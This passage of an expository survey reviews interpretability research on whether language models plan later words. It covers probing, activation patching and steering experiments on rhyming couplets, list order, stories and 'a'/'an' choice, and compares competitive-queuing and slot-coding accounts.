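A shared decoder can miss a real plan, however. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that the hidden states of a Pythia model encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural earlier in training than the model's output layer expressed it. A probe could read this information because the probe used a different direction from the output layer. A model might likewise encode a plan for later words in different directions from those it uses when it outputs them. *From Thought to Action* (2025) similarly found, in brain recordings of people typing, that the codes for successive letters overlapped in time but kept changing.

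A gradient from a shared decoder is therefore strong evidence that the words are active in a common code, but the absence of a gradient is weak evidence against a plan. Researchers need separate probes as well as the shared decoder. If the separate probes find the later words and the shared decoder doesn't, slot coding is a likely explanation.

### A direct test

The test needs lists with the same words in different orders. Every prompt could contain the words "lamp", "goat", "coin", "drum" and "fork" in the same places. A made-up name at the end would specify which four the model should write and in what order. The researchers would first train the model on what each name means. Four words have 24 possible orders. The unused fifth word would serve as a comparison, and it would vary between sets of prompts. The model should be large, because *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that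 in small open models, interventions at the line break did not control the rhyme.

The researchers would train the shared decoder on half of the orders, chosen so that each word appears equally often in each position. The decoder then couldn't use position as a substitute for the word, which matters because the MEG gradient turned out to represent mainly positions, not fingers. With balanced orders, even if "lamp" resembles "goat" or scores high in general, that can't produce a ranking that follows the order of output.

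Researchers would then apply the decoder to the other orders at each token of the lead-in "Here is the list:". They should use its raw scores for the words rather than probabilities, because probabilities must add up to 1, so one word's probability can fall just because another's rises. Before the name appears, the scores should show no trace of the order.

The next step is to change the strengths. If the directions for the first two words, $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$, have length 1 and are at right angles, the researchers can exchange the two activations with

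$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (a_2 - a_1)(\mathbf{u}_1 - \mathbf{u}_2)$$

and leave the rest of the state alone. They would also have to block attention from later positions to the name of the order. Otherwise the model could look up the correct order again. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar causal standard for planning in general: a feature has to encode the later word, and removing it has to change both that word and the ones leading up to it. For a queue, the strengths must also determine the order. If the program always takes the top-scoring token, the two words should change places at about the point where their strengths cross.

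Finally, the researchers would track all the words after each output. The model receives "lamp" as input right after producing it, so the state at that position will contain "lamp" whether or not the word is still in a plan. Measuring at a comma after each word would reduce this problem, and the unused word would provide a baseline.

The table shows what each theory predicts for the order "lamp, goat, coin, drum". The last row covers another intervention, in which the researchers replace "lamp" with "coin" in the model's output and let the model continue.

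| Measurement | Competitive queuing | Simple chaining | Slot coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared decoder during the lead-in | All four words active, ranked in order of output | Only "lamp" active | No ranking by order, though separate probes find all four words |
| New orders | Ranking follows the new order | The one active word is the new first word | Each position's probe still works, but only for that position |
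| Exchange the strengths of "lamp" and "goat" | "Goat, lamp, coin, drum" | "Goat, coin, drum" | No change |
| After "lamp" comes out | "Lamp" falls below the waiting words | "Goat" becomes active | The slots need not change |
| Replace "lamp" with "coin" | "Lamp" next, if the gradient is static | "Drum" next | "Goat" next |

CRU and chains with remote links would also show all four words in the right order during the lead-in. But after the strengths are swapped, both should continue from "goat" to "coin", while a competitive queue should go back to "lamp".

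The model might also have no plan and work out each word only when it is due. In that case, neither kind of decoder should find the later words during the lead-in, and blocking attention to the name should ruin the list. This is a serious possibility, because in this task a transformer can look up the words later and gains little by preparing them early. If the test finds no queue, researchers should repeat it with a task in which later words constrain earlier ones.

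As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published this test, or any test of competitive queuing by name in a language model. The closest work is *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), but it concerns items that the model has already read. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits such as "brave" or "patient". They trained a probe with several sets of weights and a component that learned which set to use for each character at each point in the text.

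One set of weights specialized in the current character and another in the previous one. The two were nearly unrelated (r = 0.11), so "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" had different directions. A single shared decoder would have missed much of this. If models treat upcoming words the same way, slot coding is more likely than a competitive queue.

Bogdan and Lindsey also patched states between lists with two names swapped. When the question was who came after Alice, patching the states that held Alice as the previous character moved the answer toward the person who followed her in the other list. When the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, patching the previous-character information had almost no effect, even though a probe could read the trait there. A model might likewise use a queue's gradient for one task but not for another.

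Qwen3-32B and most of the other models tested also had trouble with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which require two relationships to share one word. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models at the time, usually got them right. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest these models have better ways of holding several things at one position, so results from an open model may not carry over to the strongest ones.

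## Decoding upcoming words from a model's hidden states

Researchers have been decoding later text from models' hidden states since 2023. To support competitive queuing, their results would have to show that the same state represents several successive items, with strengths that follow the order of output. Most results don't show all of this, and some show only that the text was predictable.

### A few tokens ahead in ordinary text

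In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the coming text a single hidden state contains. They tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, on passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", but it might also contain "York" and "City". Pal and colleagues tested up to three tokens beyond the next one.

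Their simplest method was a linear map from the hidden state to a later token, with a separate map for each layer and each distance. At layer 14, in the middle of the network, the map for the token after next predicted it correctly about 25 percent of the time. A baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens was correct 20.1 percent of the time.

A second method moves the hidden state into an unrelated prompt. Pal and colleagues replaced the state at the prompt's last position with the one from "in" and let the model continue. If the state contains "New York City", the model should start writing about it. Prompts in plain English, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", revealed little, so they replaced the English with ten vectors trained to draw out the later tokens. With this learned prompt, accuracy peaked at just over 48 percent and was still 46.9 percent for the token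 three places beyond the next.

It would be easy to conclude that the state holds distant tokens about as strongly as near ones. But the method also supplies the tokens in between. Its prediction for the token $n$ places beyond the next is

$$\mathbf{p}_n = G(c_1, \ldots, c_{10},\, x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

where $G$ is the model with the transplanted state in place at $c_{10}$, the $c$'s are the trained vectors, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens that the original run produced. To predict "City", the model reads "New York" first, and "City" is a good guess after "New York" whatever the transplanted state contains. The linear maps get no such help, and at the longest distance they were right only about 15 percent of the time. Similar accuracy across distances therefore doesn't show equal activation.

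Accuracy also depended heavily on the model's confidence in its next token. For the token after next, the learned prompt was right 26 percent of the time when confidence was below 30 percent, and 95 percent of the time when it was above 90 percent, as one would expect if later tokens are readable mainly where the text is predictable. Pal and colleagues show that a single state carries information about more than the next token, but they can't show that it ranks upcoming tokens, because each distance had its own map with its own scale. Accuracy for later tokens did peak in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked in the last layer, which fits a queue.

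Ma and Rui tested longer look-ahead distances in three much larger models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. They let each model continue passages from the Pile and trained a separate probe for each distance. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than a baseline based only on token frequency. This held at every layer of all three models. Each estimate used about 21,000 test positions.

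The limit of eight tokens is partly due to the probes' training. Ma and Rui trained them on only 1,000 passages, so the probes saw few examples of most words in a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens. *LightMTP* extended such probes to 20 tokens and found that upcoming tokens could be decoded more easily from models that had also learned to predict later tokens than from ordinary ones. The steady decline in accuracy with distance may only reflect growing uncertainty about each later token.

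### The rhyme at the end of the next line

A rhyming couplet constrains a word several tokens away. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a suitable second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had the open models write new ones. They then trained probes to predict the last word of the new line from hidden states at the end of the first line and at several positions in the second.

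The rhyme was readable at the line break, an average of eight tokens before it appeared, and far more readable than ordinary text at that distance. It was also much easier to read there, and at "fright", than inside the second line. This advantage was larger in bigger models. At each layer, Ma and Rui compared the probe at the line break with the probe one token later. In the Gemma family, the largest gap was 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and 38 points in the 27-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen and Llama families, only the largest models showed a clear difference.

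In a competitive queue, "night" should stay active until it is produced, and it should have less competition as the words before it are produced. Ma and Rui found that "night" became harder to decode once the line had begun, even though its turn was getting closer. A model that stores the rhyme in one place and retrieves it through attention would produce this pattern. A queue could still exist in a form that the probes missed, but this result is not evidence for one. The probes also tested for only one word of the line, so they couldn't have detected "dawn", "end" and "night" being active at the same time.

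Attention might have copied information from "fright" to the line break without the model using it there, so Ma and Rui tested this with activation patching. They took pairs of prompts that differed in the rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied a hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If the model uses the patched state, the second line should end in a word that rhymes with "fear". One patched run produced "and hoped that someone would appear."

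They tried this with 14 models, using five pairs of prompts and 20 samples from each. The table shows how often patching all layers at one position switched the rhyme in four of the models.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching at the line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other 13 models, the switch rate there was 7 percent or less, even where a probe could easily read the rhyme. States from an unrelated sentence had almost no effect when Ma and Rui patched them in at the rhyme word, so the switch depended on what the state contained and not just on the disturbance from patching.

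Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that the rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the line break. In the early layers, the second line's rhyme depended on the state at the rhyme word. Around layer 30 this effect dropped sharply and the effect of the line break rose, peaking at layer 33, where patching switched the rhyme in 63 percent of second lines. With only five pairs of prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 percent. Steering, which used many more examples, showed the same pattern and reached rates of 85 to 95 percent at the line break.

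Ma and Rui traced the movement of rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They first swapped only the state at the rhyme word and recorded each head's output at the line break. They then ran the original couplet, replacing only those heads' outputs with the recorded ones. Replacing all five together switched the rhyme 57 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole state. Randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

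This is good evidence that one model prepares for a rhyme at the line break and uses what it prepares. It is less clear that the model has picked a word by then. Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed with "fear" as a success, so the model could represent only the sound at the line break and choose the word later. Their prompts also supplied the first three words of the second line, so the patch could not affect how the line began. Other rhyme experiments have addressed whether a planned rhyme shapes the words leading up to it.

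### How the task changes the range

In a competitive queue with a static gradient, the plan is complete before the first response, so an early state should predict the whole sequence. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, examined a task in which the early states did not predict the whole sequence. They asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to guess the heights in centimeters of people drawn at random from the UK population. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 numbers, each beginning with a different number between 151 and 220.

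For each distance, Yan and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a later number from a hidden state. The share of the variation in the later numbers that the regression explained ($R^2$) fell sharply as the distance increased. Hidden states at commas carried information about coming numbers even in the early layers. At a number, the early and middle layers mostly represented that number, and only the later layers carried information about coming ones.

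They then moved along the sequence with the distance fixed at eight tokens, which reaches from any comma to the third number ahead. As the models' own output accumulated, $R^2$ rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen. Yan and colleagues attribute this rise to the model's greater familiarity with its own text. A human-written prompt is slightly unfamiliar, so many continuations are plausible and the plan keeps shifting. The plan settles as more of the model's own output enters the context.

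A second experiment tested whether this unfamiliarity also biases the start of a sequence. The models read 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution and continued the series. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after these series and 9.4 after series it had generated itself. But in two of the seven conditions, Llama's first number was further from the true mean after its own series. For Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two kinds of series was statistically reliable.

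Repetition in the text could explain the rise in $R^2$ more simply. The program always took the top-scoring token, which can easily lead a model into a repeating pattern, so the third number ahead may already be in the text. Yan and colleagues asked for independent guesses to avoid this, but that doesn't guarantee the guesses were independent. A regression on the preceding numbers alone would have shown how much the hidden states added. Each regression for a single position also had thousands of input values but only 69 sequences to fit, and Yan and colleagues describe $R^2$ as a measure of fit without mentioning sequences held back for testing. Any overfitting would raise the $R^2$ values, though it would not obviously make them increase along the sequence.

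The low early values are also hard to interpret. Because there was no randomness, the starting number determined the entire sequence. The first states therefore contained everything needed to work out all 60 numbers, but not in a form that a regression could extract. The experiment shows how predictability changed over a sequence, but it provides no evidence that the states represented several upcoming numbers at once or that the strengths of those numbers followed their order.

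*Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids probes for particular words. The researchers trained small transformers and compressed their hidden states into a limited set of codes. One code, $A$, summarized everything the model had computed while reading the prompt. Another, $B$, summarized the last-layer state from which the model chose a particular later token. They then measured the mutual information between the two:

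$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if knowing $A$ doesn't help predict $B$, and it grows as $A$ narrows down $B$. The researchers use it to compare positions within a task, not as a direct measure of planning.

In a model trained on an artificial grammar, the hidden states carried the most information about the first token and about a fifth as much about the token ten places later. The pattern was different in models that had to write a route from point 1 to point 2 in a small network of numbered points, using a prompt that listed the links in random order. When the route had two intermediate points, the prompt states carried more information about the second than about the first. The researchers suggest that the second is easier to determine from the links, as it is for a person who works backward from the goal.

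This pattern is the reverse of an activation gradient, in which the first item should be the strongest. It is only weak evidence against a queue, because mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another, not how active an item is. But it shows that the information a model's hidden states carry about upcoming words doesn't have to decline with distance.

Each network also contained a second correct route and a decoy route that did not work. In the problems the model solved, its prompt states carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy. With longer routes, which the model found only 60 percent of the time, the ratio was 1.45. A version also trained to predict several tokens ahead had ratios of 6.3 and 1.8. The three routes shared no intermediate points, so overlap can't explain the difference.

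If these unused points are active alongside the points on the chosen route, a queue that suppresses each point after output would eventually leave the unused ones as the strongest. The model would then start to write them unless something separated the two routes. The experiment suggests that a model can prepare for several possible futures, but it did not test for a ranked series because it measured only one later position, or one whole route, at a time.

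### Whole answers and paragraphs

Some properties of a response, such as its length, are not located at any single point in it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict six properties of a response from hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The six properties were the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether that answer would be correct, and whether the model's judgment of a statement would match the facts.

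The probes could predict all six to some degree in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They still worked, though less well, on new sets of questions for the same task. Within a model family, probes on larger models were better at predicting length and the story's animal. The probes also predicted the length of a response far better than the models did when prompted for an estimate.

The animal is closer to an item in a queue than length, correctness or the number of steps, because it is a word that the model will produce later. The other three are not items in a sequence, so they can't form a queue. Dong and colleagues applied their animal probe at successive points in the text before the animal appeared. Its accuracy was high at first, lower in the middle and high again toward the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, followed by word-by-word writing and then a return to the plan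 as the context fills in. Because they used the same probe throughout, the drop could also mean that the model changed how it represented the animal. In either case there was only one item, and Dong and colleagues say that its influence on the text remains to be tested.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* argues against equating decoding with planning, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers repeated the animal experiment and could predict the animal in Llama-3-8B about as well as Dong and colleagues had. But when they replaced all the states at the last token of one prompt with those from another, the second prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of stories, and in most stories the animal didn't change. The information the probe read at the last token evidently had little effect on the animal, though the model could have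 stored its choice at earlier tokens as well.

The answer to a question may also be unreadable because the model hasn't worked it out yet. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied the reasoning that models write out before answering. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on 12 kinds of problem. One was to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. In the smaller model, a probe's accuracy at predicting the answer stayed near 50 percent, the level of guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then exceeded 90 percent. On easier questions, the early states gave a rough indication of the answer, which fits what Dong and colleagues found for multiple-choice common-sense questions. A queue can't hold an item that the model has yet to compute, so tasks like digit counting are poorly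 suited to testing for one.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover an entire upcoming paragraph from the model's hidden state at the paragraph break. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B and used two methods. One moved the state into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. The other used a linear map to turn the state into a summary vector, which a separate program converted into text. They scored the results by similarity to the real paragraph. Unrelated text scored 0.20, and a new paragraph generated from the full context scored 0.82. The first method scored 0.43 and the second 0.55. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50, so the state was roughly as informative as those five tokens.

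The state contained mostly the subject. With the linear map, 76 percent of the recovered paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3 percent shared details backed by supporting facts. When the model wrote from the state instead, the corresponding figures were 43 and 15 percent. Recovering an outline of the whole document from the state after the prompt worked less well, with even minimal shared detail in only 24 percent of cases. Neither method of recovering paragraphs shows that a paragraph's successive words were active together. The linear map uses a summary vector that describes the paragraph as a whole, and in the other method the model writes new text one token at a time.

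Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the next topic appears in Gemma-2-9B's hidden states, using 20 pairs of topics, such as a paragraph on blockchain followed by one on Mayan architecture. Text generated from states before the paragraph break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second topic, compared with 0.48 for states at the break and 0.65 for states after it. The researchers conclude that the model plans one paragraph at a time.

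That may be right, but the method would miss a queue of topics. A model that continues from a state in the middle of the first paragraph will write about the first topic, because that topic is the strongest. If the second topic were already active but weaker, the text would show little sign of it. To detect it, researchers would have to measure how strongly the same state represents each topic, as Kornysheva and colleagues did with finger presses.

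### Several events ahead in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) have come closest to decoding a series of later items, in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, instructed only to write a long story. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and gave each one or more labels for what changed: a character's inner state, a relationship, or the outside world. At the end of each event, Jung and colleagues used probes to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on.

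In all four models, the probes beat a baseline that used only label frequency for at least the next four events. Events were a few hundred characters apart, so this is much further ahead than eight tokens. A single state therefore carried information about several successive events, though the probes' advantage generally shrank with distance.

Jung and colleagues also trained similar probes on two kinds of summary vectors that a separate model had made from the story so far, a comparison that would have helped with the random heights. If the text alone allows equally good predictions, the hidden states need not contain anything beyond what a reader could infer. In all four models, the hidden states predicted the next event better than both kinds of summary did. For events after the next one, they never reliably beat both.

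Beyond the next event, the results show only that events can be predicted from the hidden state. A story about a failing marriage will have many events that change a relationship, at every distance, and a state that represents "this is a story about a marriage" would predict them without representing any particular event. Jung and colleagues similarly point out that broad constraints on what may happen could explain why prediction works so far ahead. Each distance again had its own probes, so the decline with distance can't be used to measure relative strength.

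They also used a probe to influence the stories. In OLMo-3.1-32B, they added the direction for an upcoming relationship event to the hidden state at every step. At the second-highest strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24. Because they intervened throughout the story, the result is not evidence about which event would come first. The same procedure failed in Gemma-4-31B, even though the probe predicted relationship events well there too. At higher strengths, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of these events, and much of the text broke down.

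## Changing a planned word and watching the text change

The story experiment changed the hidden states at every step, so it could not show when a model selects something it will write later. Researchers can test this more precisely with rhyming verse by changing the model's state at one position before a line begins, then checking whether the line's last word changes and whether the words leading up to it change too.

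In forward planning, a model holds an internal representation of a later word, and that representation causes the model to produce the word. In backward planning, the model also uses the representation to choose the words that come before it. A competitive queue requires something like forward planning but not backward planning. In "a loving shepherd", for example, the model can queue "shepherd" without using it to choose "loving".

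### A carrot and a rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the rhyme experiment that Anthropic summarized in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking its most likely token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

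To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary model that stands in for the small networks in the model's layers and describes their output with 30 million sparse features. From it they built an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which others on the way to the output. The graph led back to the line break after "it", although they had expected rhyme and meaning to combine only at the end of the second line. Features at "it" represented the sound of the rhyme, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

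The graph describes the auxiliary model, which only approximates Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit". The model also dropped the comparison "like a", which the "rabbit" features had produced in the original line by promoting features for comparisons. These changes are evidence of both forward and backward planning.

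They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," one line ended in "the meadow's verdant green" and another in "a lone white rabbit". Both lines make sense, but neither rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme. One of the successes they list ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as much as the word.

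It is less clear how often the model plans like this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are cases where it worked.

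In the carrot couplet, two candidates for the last word are active at once, and when researchers suppress the stronger one, the model writes the other. This looks a little like the choice layer of a competitive queue, but both words compete for a single place, as "loving" and "jealous" do after "The Lord is a", whereas a queue holds successive items. To find a queue, researchers would have to look at the line break for successive words such as "starving" and "rabbit". In this experiment, they looked only for the last word.

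The injection results are also hard to reconcile with a queue that uses a static gradient. In such a queue, stronger words come out earlier, so boosting "rabbit" at the line break should move it forward, perhaps to the start of the line, but Claude put it at the end. Something other than strength must have placed it there, as if the line had a slot for its rhyme word. A queue with a moving context could produce the same result if the injected word were linked to the code for the end of the line, but the position code would then determine most of the order.

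Another difference is that an item in a competitive queue stays active until its turn comes, whereas the features for the planned words were active only at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at each position in turn, and the final word changed only when they steered at the line break. If the planned word had stayed active, steering a few words later should also have worked. It seems more likely that the keys and values stored at the line break hold the word and that later positions retrieve it through attention, though the transcoder could have missed a weaker trace of the word at the positions in between. A separate set of features, which promote "rabbit" as the next word, becomes active just before the model writes it.

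### Changing the rhyme in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Claude, and training a transcoder is expensive. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used plain steering vectors to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "wing" or with "air". To steer from the first of these to the second, they added the vector

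$$\mathbf{s} = 1.5\,\bigl(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{air}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{wing}}\bigr)$$

to one hidden state. Each $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average state, at the same layer and position, over 85 first lines from that family. They steered either at the last word of the first line or at the line break, and sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 test lines.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Except in a few of the models that were worst at rhyming, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one. This alone is weak evidence of a plan. If steering makes the state at "wing" look like the state at "air", a model that retrieves the rhyme only at the end of the second line will also produce the new one.

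The words before the rhyme are more informative than the rhyme itself. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it toward words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines diverge after "Soaring above", four words before the rhyme.

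To measure this, they devised a regeneration test. They took a second line the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model supply the missing word. With no first line to rhyme with, the model should return to "trick" or a similar word only if the rest of the line makes such a word likely. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, the new word fit the steered rhyme almost as often as it fit the original rhyme in ordinary lines.

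A model could pass the first part of this test without planning. It could improvise until a rhyming word happened to fit and end the line there, and the line would still seem to lead toward that word. Steering makes this explanation less likely because it also changed the model's preferred token at earlier points in the line, though those earlier changes don't necessarily help the rhyme.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen say that a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word some distance ahead and to write a context that suits it. They give the example of a model that already represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas". Removing that representation might well stop the model from writing "Austin", but "is" comes next whatever the capital, so the example fails the second condition.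 The representation would still qualify as an item in a competitive queue, so a model could fail this test and still have a queue.

In one experiment, researchers steered five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using sparse features for rhyme sounds. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. In the two largest models, up to about 40 percent of the second lines then had the new rhyme. This is a reasonable result, since the best of these models normally finds a perfect rhyme only about 60 percent of the time.

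The steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. To test whether these changes made the new rhyme more likely, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model fill it in while they kept steering. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original wording as after the steered wording, so Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward in couplets but hardly plan backward.

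The researchers did find some planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active in the largest model before it wrote "in the night". When they steered with such features while the models continued children's stories, larger models wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word more often than smaller ones did.

#### When the model uses the rhyme

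To use a stored rhyme, the model has to retrieve it at the right time. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of this retrieval to two attention heads. Throughout the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they significantly affect the output only at certain positions, usually toward the end of the line. In four couplets, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred its original continuation to the steered one. Changing only the two heads' outputs, to what they were under steering, reproduced 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect on this preference.

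The larger Qwen-3 models have features that become active when a line of verse is about to end, and these features direct attention back to the rhyme. Models can also track length more exactly. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies "countdown" attention heads in a model asked, for example, to write a 10-word sentence that ends in "telescope". When the requested length was ten words or fewer, nearly all of the model's sentences matched it exactly.

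These signals resemble the end signal in Henson's start-end model of human memory. They could serve as the context layer of a competitive queue, but they would work just as well with a slot, because a signal that marks the end of the line can retrieve the rhyme word whether or not other words are queued.

### One word ahead

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, which the model has not written yet. Hanna and Ameisen gave their five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". All five predicted "a" correctly in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well with "an", and the two smallest always predicted "a".

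In the largest model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and they promoted other features that favor "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. In examples where a model wrongly chose "a", multiplying the features for the planned word by five greatly improved its choice of article. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they apparently have the same mechanism but often fail to activate it strongly enough. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the planned word's features had much effect when the correct article was "a", which seems to be the default.

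Hanna and Ameisen use sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1", to answer the objection that "an accountant" is a single unit for the model, like a long word split into tokens, and so involves no planning. "Is 1 dog left" is hard to see as one long word. On these sentences, the smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had the later word available and did not use it to choose the verb.

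In a similar experiment on Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues asked how many keys were left when 4 of 7 were lost, and had the model continue from "Now there". Steering toward the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93 percent of its answers and "1" in 58 percent. The steering must have changed the number directly, and not just through the verb, because the model never answered "1" when the researchers simply wrote "is" into the prompt. Steering worked unusually well on this question, though. Over the whole test set, it changed the number in at most 9 percent of answers.

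Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how three models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters choose between "a" and "an". They first looked for a direction in the models' token vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest, by training a classifier on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". The classifier was correct on 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", so the direction reflects sound and not just spelling.

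They then trained a linear map from the hidden state used to predict the article to the state one token later, which is used to predict the following word. In the late layers, the right word was among the map's top five predictions about 90 percent of the time. They also carried the vowel direction back through the map and moved the earlier state along the resulting direction. At the best layers, this flipped the article in 84 to 90 percent of cases.

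Kim and Lee kept only passages in which the model's top predictions matched both the article and the next word. Their result therefore describes cases in which small models succeed. It doesn't show that they succeed often, so it is consistent with the finding that Qwen-3 models below 14 billion parameters often get "an" wrong.

The flips may also have another explanation. By the late layers, the model may already have chosen the article, and a map trained to predict the following word can use that choice, because "an" is followed by a vowel sound. The direction Kim and Lee carried back could then be largely the direction for "an" itself, and steering along it would change the article directly rather than through the expected word. They acknowledge that their method does not identify the exact computation. The features for "accountant" are better evidence that the later word comes first in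 the causal chain, since Hanna and Ameisen found that the effect of these features depended largely on other features in between.

A single state can hold information about two successive words, the article and the one after it, which is relevant to competitive queuing. But the later word selects the earlier one, so removing "accountant" also weakens "an". In a competitive queue, removing the second item should leave the first at least as strong as before.

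### Changes that work only at the last moment

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the suppress-and-inject experiment on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth stopped just before its last word, at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected one for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 46 percent at one position and stayed near 5 in 100 million at all the others.

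The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude, the position whose state carries the planned word and affects the later text. A correction in July 2026 withdrew that claim. In the small models, the effective position is the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. Intervening at the line break, which mattered in Claude, had no effect. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can change a word just as the model is about to write it, which would also be true of a model that never looked ahead.

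Jacopin's follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, extended the experiment to two Qwen3 models and showed that the location of the effect means little. Random features also had their greatest influence at the last token, because it is closest to the output. The rhyme features differed from the random ones by having a larger effect. In Gemma, no random feature raised the probability of the word it promoted most above 4 in a million.

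The small models may have had no chance to plan because the prompt already contained most of the line, so Jacopin injected a word at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same.

This is what a competitive queue would do if someone boosted a waiting word until it was the strongest. But Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote as the next token, so the result can be explained without a queue. A queue would also have to produce the displaced word next, which the experiment did not test.

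The choice of features might also explain the missing rhyme effect, since a plan could use features that the search overlooked, so the last experiment didn't rely on features. Jacopin replaced the entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 1.4 percent, so in models of this size the state at the line break has almost no effect on the rhyme.

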